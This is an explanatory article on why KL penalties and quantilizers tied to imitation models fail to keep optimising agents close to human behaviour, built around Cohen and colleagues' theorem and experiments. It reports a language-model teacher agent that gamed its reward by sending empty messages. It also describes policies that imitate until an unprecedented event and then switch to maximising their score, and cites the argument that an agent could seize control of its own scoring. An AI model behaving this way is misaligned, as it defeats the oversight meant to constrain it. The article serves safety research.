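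Their imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrators' actions. It first weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and then increases the weight of programs that predict the actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

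Suppose no request in the log was in Welsh. One program handles requests in any language as a real clerk would, so it would ask a colleague to translate a Welsh one. Another does the same until the first Welsh request arrives and then does whatever earns the highest score. Both fit the 10,000 records equally well, so the log can't change their relative weights. The second program has less weight because it is a little longer, but the imitator can't discard it.

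Theorem 1 makes this argument general. Take any event E that has never happened before, such as the first Welsh request, and any target below the best achievable expected score. When E happens, there is a policy that beats the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than about

d + K(score) + K(E) + K(target) bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. (The target term strictly refers to the target multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.)

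The proof starts with any program ν in the imitator's collection and builds a second program, ν′, that behaves like ν until E happens and then follows the high-scoring policy. Describing this switch takes at most Δ extra bits, where Δ is the sum above, so the starting weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so their relative weights stay the same however many demonstrations there are. When E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's weight predicts the high-scoring policy. The penalty for following this policy is therefore at most Δ bits.

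The bound does not depend on what the demonstrators would have done or on how long the agent goes on acting. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, it would average just 0.0007 nats per reply over a million replies. The agent can also save its allowed divergence by imitating people until something unprecedented happens.

More demonstrations help only by using up the simple new events, so that the simplest one left takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from even enormous data sets.

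The theorem doesn't show that the high-scoring policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that claim with earlier arguments that scores leave out things people care about, and that a capable agent could secure a nearly perfect score by taking control of how people calculate it. They acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic, but they treat it as a model of extremely careful prediction and argue that a problem with it should make us wary of real systems as they become more careful.

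### The direction of the divergence

Training an imitator on log loss gives a small KL(p‖g), the divergence from people to the imitator. A KL penalty limits KL(π‖g), the divergence from the agent to the imitator. But the engineers care about KL(π‖p), the divergence from the agent to people, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

For example, suppose clerks never steal and the imitator steals once in 10,000 replies but otherwise copies them perfectly. KL(p‖g) is then 0.0001 nats. If the agent acts as the imitator does, KL(π‖g) is zero, but KL(π‖p) is infinite because the agent sometimes steals, which has zero probability under p.

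*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the divergence from an imitator to an expert. The imitator combines the expert's recorded frequencies with a smoothing distribution, and the bound includes a term for the divergence from the smoothing distribution to the expert. That term is infinite if the smoothing distribution gives weight to an action the expert never takes, such as theft, so this method can't help with those actions.

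Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions with the highest possible expected score gain probability, even if the base distribution matches human behaviour perfectly. An agent with an allowed distance of 0.05 could move 5% of its probability to the best-scoring reply, even if people never give it.

### The teacher who said nothing

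Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base distribution for the teacher's lines.

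In industry, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward for each token. Cohen and colleagues found this penalty hard to tune, because the agent either learned a rewarding strategy, after which the penalty had no effect, or never learned one. They instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

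With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the rating model gave a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, the teacher could collect many such rewards before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or keep the student silent, but the teacher still used most of it to move towards silence.

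Most of the agents' divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Similarly, in the proof of Theorem 1, switching to a simple pattern adds divergence only once. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without changing the limit on total divergence, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

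They then asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The experiment shows that an agent can stay close to a predictive model by this measure and still behave in a way that few teachers would. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It also covers only one task and one model, and the model is now old.

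Since Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025, other research has found related problems with KL penalties. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself reduces the variety of a model's output, whichever training algorithm the developer uses. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that the penalty was not enough to keep a mathematics model both stable and improving during long training. It explains that the penalty discourages outputs unlikely under the reference model but doesn't discourage abandoning good outputs that the reference would have given. The silent teacher both took up an unlikely pattern and dropped almost everything else a teacher might say. Neither study repeats the teacher experiment, so its exact results still come only from those six agents.

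### Counting silent teachers

Cohen and colleagues also believe that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats away from the process that produced Mixtral's training text. If people do something with probability r and an agent always does it, the agent's KL divergence from people is at least ln(1/r). This exceeds 10 nats when r is below e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. They judge it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like the student's.

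They offer this as a guess, but anyone with enough transcripts could check it. If about 66,000 human conversations contained no silent teacher, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 22,000 with 95% confidence. As with the threats at the help desk, the count would need a definition of "silent teacher" fixed in advance and conversations that Mixtral hadn't trained on. The transcripts would also have to come from the same sort of text as Mixtral's training data. Recordings of real lessons would measure a different rate, since written text may contain broken or empty transcripts that a classroom wouldn't produce.

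The figure of 66,000 assumes that the agent is silent in every conversation, but the 10-nat agent succeeded only partly. If it were silent in 80% of conversations, the human rate would have to be below about one in 500,000 for the divergence to exceed 10 nats. Confirming that would take about 1.5 million conversations with no silent teacher.

### Restricting the base to seen actions

The simplest remedy is to remove every unseen reply from the base distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities. A quantilizer or KL-regularised agent can't raise a probability of zero, so it will never give a reply that isn't in the log, however high that reply scores.

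Good–Turing estimates the error from this restriction in advance. Removing U from the clerks' distribution takes away a total probability of M, and rescaling adds the same total to the logged replies. The total variation distance between the clerks and the restricted distribution is therefore exactly M, or about 3% for the help desk. A restricted imitator is at least this far from the clerks, and farther if it also gets the logged replies wrong.

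The 3% loss is an average, and the loss can be much larger for some kinds of request. In the earlier example, 60% of what clerks do with bereavement requests is missing from the log. For a kind of request that has never arisen, there are no logged replies to choose from, so the restricted system would have to pass it to a clerk. The system would also miss any unlogged reply that is better than all the logged ones, though people often want an optimiser to find such replies.

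The restriction doesn't make the logged replies safe, either. If a clerk once sent a customer someone else's address, that reply is in the log. If its base probability is one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could send it 1% of the time. The engineers could require at least two records of each reply, which would increase the restriction's loss from about 3% to 5%, or remove harmful replies by hand.

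Free text would also require a program that decides whether a new wording belongs to a logged group. Suppose this filter wrongly accepts some unlogged replies, and the imitator produces such replies once in 10,000 times. If those replies score well, the quantilizer can raise them to 1% of its output, amplifying the filter's rare mistakes as it did the imitator's.

### An imitator that asks for help

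*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed to avoid giving any action more probability than the demonstrator does. Like the ideal imitator above, it weighs many possible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in a leading set, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator what to do.

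Suppose two leading models disagree about the first Welsh request. One assigns a 70% probability to a refund and 30% to store credit. The other assigns 65% to a refund, 25% to store credit and 10% to theft. The imitator refunds the money 65% of the time, offers store credit 25% of the time, never steals, and asks a clerk the remaining 10% of the time.

A model belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the set is at most α/w.

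As long as the true model stays in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action can't exceed the true one. Cohen and colleagues use this to fix the KL penalty. If the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, an agent's divergence from people can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so an agent kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of people. If people never take some action, an agent with a finite budget can't take it either.

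For the help desk, the same inequality means W can't exceed M. But W could still be as high as 3%, in which case a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give only unlogged replies. The pessimistic imitator prevents the optimiser from using actions that people never take, but the optimiser can still make people's rare actions common.

The guarantee assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say this is unrealistic in many settings. The designers must also choose α without knowing w. If w is one in a million and they accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be one in 100 million.

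The imitator asks for help less and less often, but the proven limit on its requests is extremely loose. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

In a toy example, the imitator takes over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The example has 17 possible actions, about half a million possible models, and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 490 times per run on average, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly one recommendation in 25.

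Their limit on the chance of a bad event has the same weakness. In the toy example, it falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than one divided by a number with more than ten quadrillion digits. The limit is useful mainly for events the demonstrator would never cause, for which it is zero. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, says that its authors thought the bounds could be made much tighter.

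The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions might be a start. They hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because models trained in similar ways may all overlook the same possibility. They also accept that tying an agent to human behaviour may stop it doing much better than people, and that someone must be available to answer its questions.

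### Collecting more demonstrations

A larger log reduces M, and with it the part of the problem that remains even for a perfect copy. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to give unlogged replies at most 1% of the time, the help desk's M must fall from 3% to 0.01%. If the log's tail keeps following a power law with the exponent of 0.3 estimated earlier, M falls in proportion to n^(−0.7). The engineers would then need about 3,500 times as many records, or 35 million, plus the 30,000 or more fresh replies for the test. If clerks have only a few thousand possible replies, far fewer records would be enough.

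This calculation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. Theorem 1 concerns events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues show that extra data helps very slowly with these. A log of 35 million English requests would make unlogged replies to English requests rare, but it would contain no direct evidence of how clerks handle the first Welsh request.

More data may not make the imitator a faithful copy either. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a case in which a learner can earn the maximum reward without seeing any demonstrations, but can't match a particular demonstrator's distribution however many it sees. The paper argues that a learner should aim to match the demonstrator's reward instead. That is reasonable if the reward measures everything people care about. An optimiser needs a trustworthy base distribution because its score leaves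 some of those things out, so the help desk still needs a faithful imitator.

### Defect or sound prediction

*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation learning, treats it as a fault when an imitator gives probability to actions absent from its demonstrations. An imitator that makes one mistake can end up in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it may "hallucinate" an action and drift farther from what the expert would do. For a robot or a car, the remedy is to stop the imitator from acting on such guesses.

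As a predictor, an imitator is right to give new actions some probability, because people do take them. Giving some probability to an action that people turn out never to take can also be reasonable, because the imitator may have had no evidence against it. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a day that stays dry hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The two views concern different uses of the same probability, so they conflict less than they seem to. Log loss penalises an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little to something they don't. If an imitator gives theft a probability of 0.0001 and clerks never steal, its loss rises by 0.0001 nats per reply, which is too small to notice. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply that probability by 100, producing one theft in every hundred replies. In an optimiser's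 base distribution, overestimating the probability of a harmful action is therefore usually a worse mistake than underestimating it.

Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers shouldn't aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when they want a base distribution for an optimiser, although it predicts very well. The help desk could keep an ordinary imitator to forecast what clerks will do, and give the optimiser a more restricted one that passes unfamiliar requests to a clerk.
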